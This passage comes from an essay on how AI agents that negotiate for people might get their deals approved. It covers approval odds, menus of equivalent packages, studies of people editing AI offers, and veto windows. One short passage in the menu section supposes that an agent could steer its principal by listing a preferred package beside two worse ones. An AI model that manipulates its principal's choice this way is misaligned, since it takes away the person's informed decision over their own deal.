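Renegotiation is harder when many parties have to approve the same text. Suppose each principal has a 20% chance of rejecting a draft because of some term, whatever the others do. Two principals would both approve a draft 64% of the time, but ten would all approve it about 11% of the time. If every rejection led to a new draft with the same odds, ten principals would need about nine drafts on average. In practice, rejections would probably become rarer as agents learned what people disliked, but a change that satisfies one party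 can upset another.

The agents could collect all the objections before changing anything, and ask for new approval only from principals whom the changes made worse off. They could also let a deal pass without everyone's consent, but those who voted against it would be bound by terms they had refused.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents negotiated packages covering five issues, and four of them had to accept a package for it to pass. In the baseline games, GPT-5.4 Mini agents without explicit reasoning agreed 99.5% of the time, but 67.8% of outcomes were invalid agreements, in which an agent accepted less than it would have had without a deal. With reasoning, invalid agreements fell to 14.7% of outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents made no invalid agreements but reached agreement only 47% of the time.

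Both patterns would make human approval harder. Agents that agree too easily will bring back deals that their principals should refuse, while cautious agents may never agree on a replacement for a refused deal. The experiment did not let humans send a deal back, so it cannot show how many rounds of negotiation approval would take.

### Choosing among complete packages

A menu avoids many of these problems because every option is already a finished deal. Negotiators often offer the other side several packages at once, each worth about the same to themselves. *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing this approach with offering a single package. The dilemma is that negotiators who reveal their priorities can find better trades but are easier to exploit. In the experiments, negotiators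 who offered several packages created more value, claimed more of it, and had better relations with the other side.

In *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, Harvard's negotiation program recommends offering three packages, because three are enough to learn what the other side prefers without overwhelming it. The café's agent could offer these three, each worth 50 to the café.

| Package, all with prompt payment | Café | Bakery, as its agent believes | Bakery, in fact |
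|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery before six | 50 | 50 | −20 |
| Delivery at half past six, and the bakery pays 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Delivery at nine, and the bakery pays 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the bakery's agent chooses, it picks delivery before six and the owner loses 20. If it forwards all three offers, the owner picks half past six and gains 40. The café's agent could write this menu using only the value of each package to the café, without any information about the bakery's driver. A mistake by the bakery's agent therefore cannot affect the menu unless that agent removes the offers it rates as worse before the owner sees them.

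The owner also has a real choice, because the café has already agreed to all three packages and whichever one the owner picks takes effect. Applying the research here is an inference, since the experiments tested offers between opposing negotiators, not menus that agents show to their own principals.

Agents still write the menu, and whichever agent writes it can steer the choice. An agent trying to secure delivery before six could list that package alongside two worse ones. Even an honest menu leaves out most possibilities. If the café's agent had not generated the half-past-six package, it would be missing from the menu, and none of the listed packages would be better for the owner than walking away.

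Principals should therefore be able to reject the menu and ask for another package that meets a condition they name. For example, the bakery's owner could ask for the best deal that doesn't need a second driver. This combines the menu with renegotiation, but the agents reopen the deal only if none of the first packages is acceptable.

People may also find it hard to judge which package is better. In Anthropic's office marketplace, participants ranked the complete bundles of goods their agents had bought and sold in four versions of the market. Anthropic reported that, of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed version and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker's. The stronger model generally got better prices, but some people may have cared more about which goods they got. A principal's choice from a menu can reflect what they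 want without being evidence that the agent bargained well.

### What happens when people edit AI proposals

No published experiment appears to have let people approve some terms of a deal made by AI agents and refuse others. The closest study is *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person privately knew what the chips were worth to them, and a typical offer might be seven red chips for three green ones.

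Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested offers that the player could use, change or ignore. A coach commented on offers the player had drafted. A delegate could bargain on the player's behalf. Players could also decline the help.

The adviser was the most popular: 44% of players preferred it, and 19% preferred the delegate. But groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's offers created more joint value than the players' own, but players with an adviser or a coach often ignored the AI or changed its offers to more cautious ones, such as even swaps.

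This suggests that people can damage good deals by editing them one piece at a time. But the players were changing offers before anyone had accepted them, not refusing terms of a finished agreement. They had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten of them to respond, which may have led some players to ignore it. The chips' values were also fixed in advance, so players could not correct the AI about something it had failed to learn, as the bakery's owner needs to. Zhu and colleagues add that even swaps may help build trust in longer relationships, an effect their short games could not measure.

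One proposal is a veto window, in which the agent makes a deal, shows the user the terms and the reasons for them, and carries it out unless the user objects in time. The user can stop the whole deal but not change part of it. Silence counts as consent, as it does for states that receive notice of a reservation. That is reasonable for a cheap purchase but not for a lease, because a tenant who missed the notification would be bound by it.
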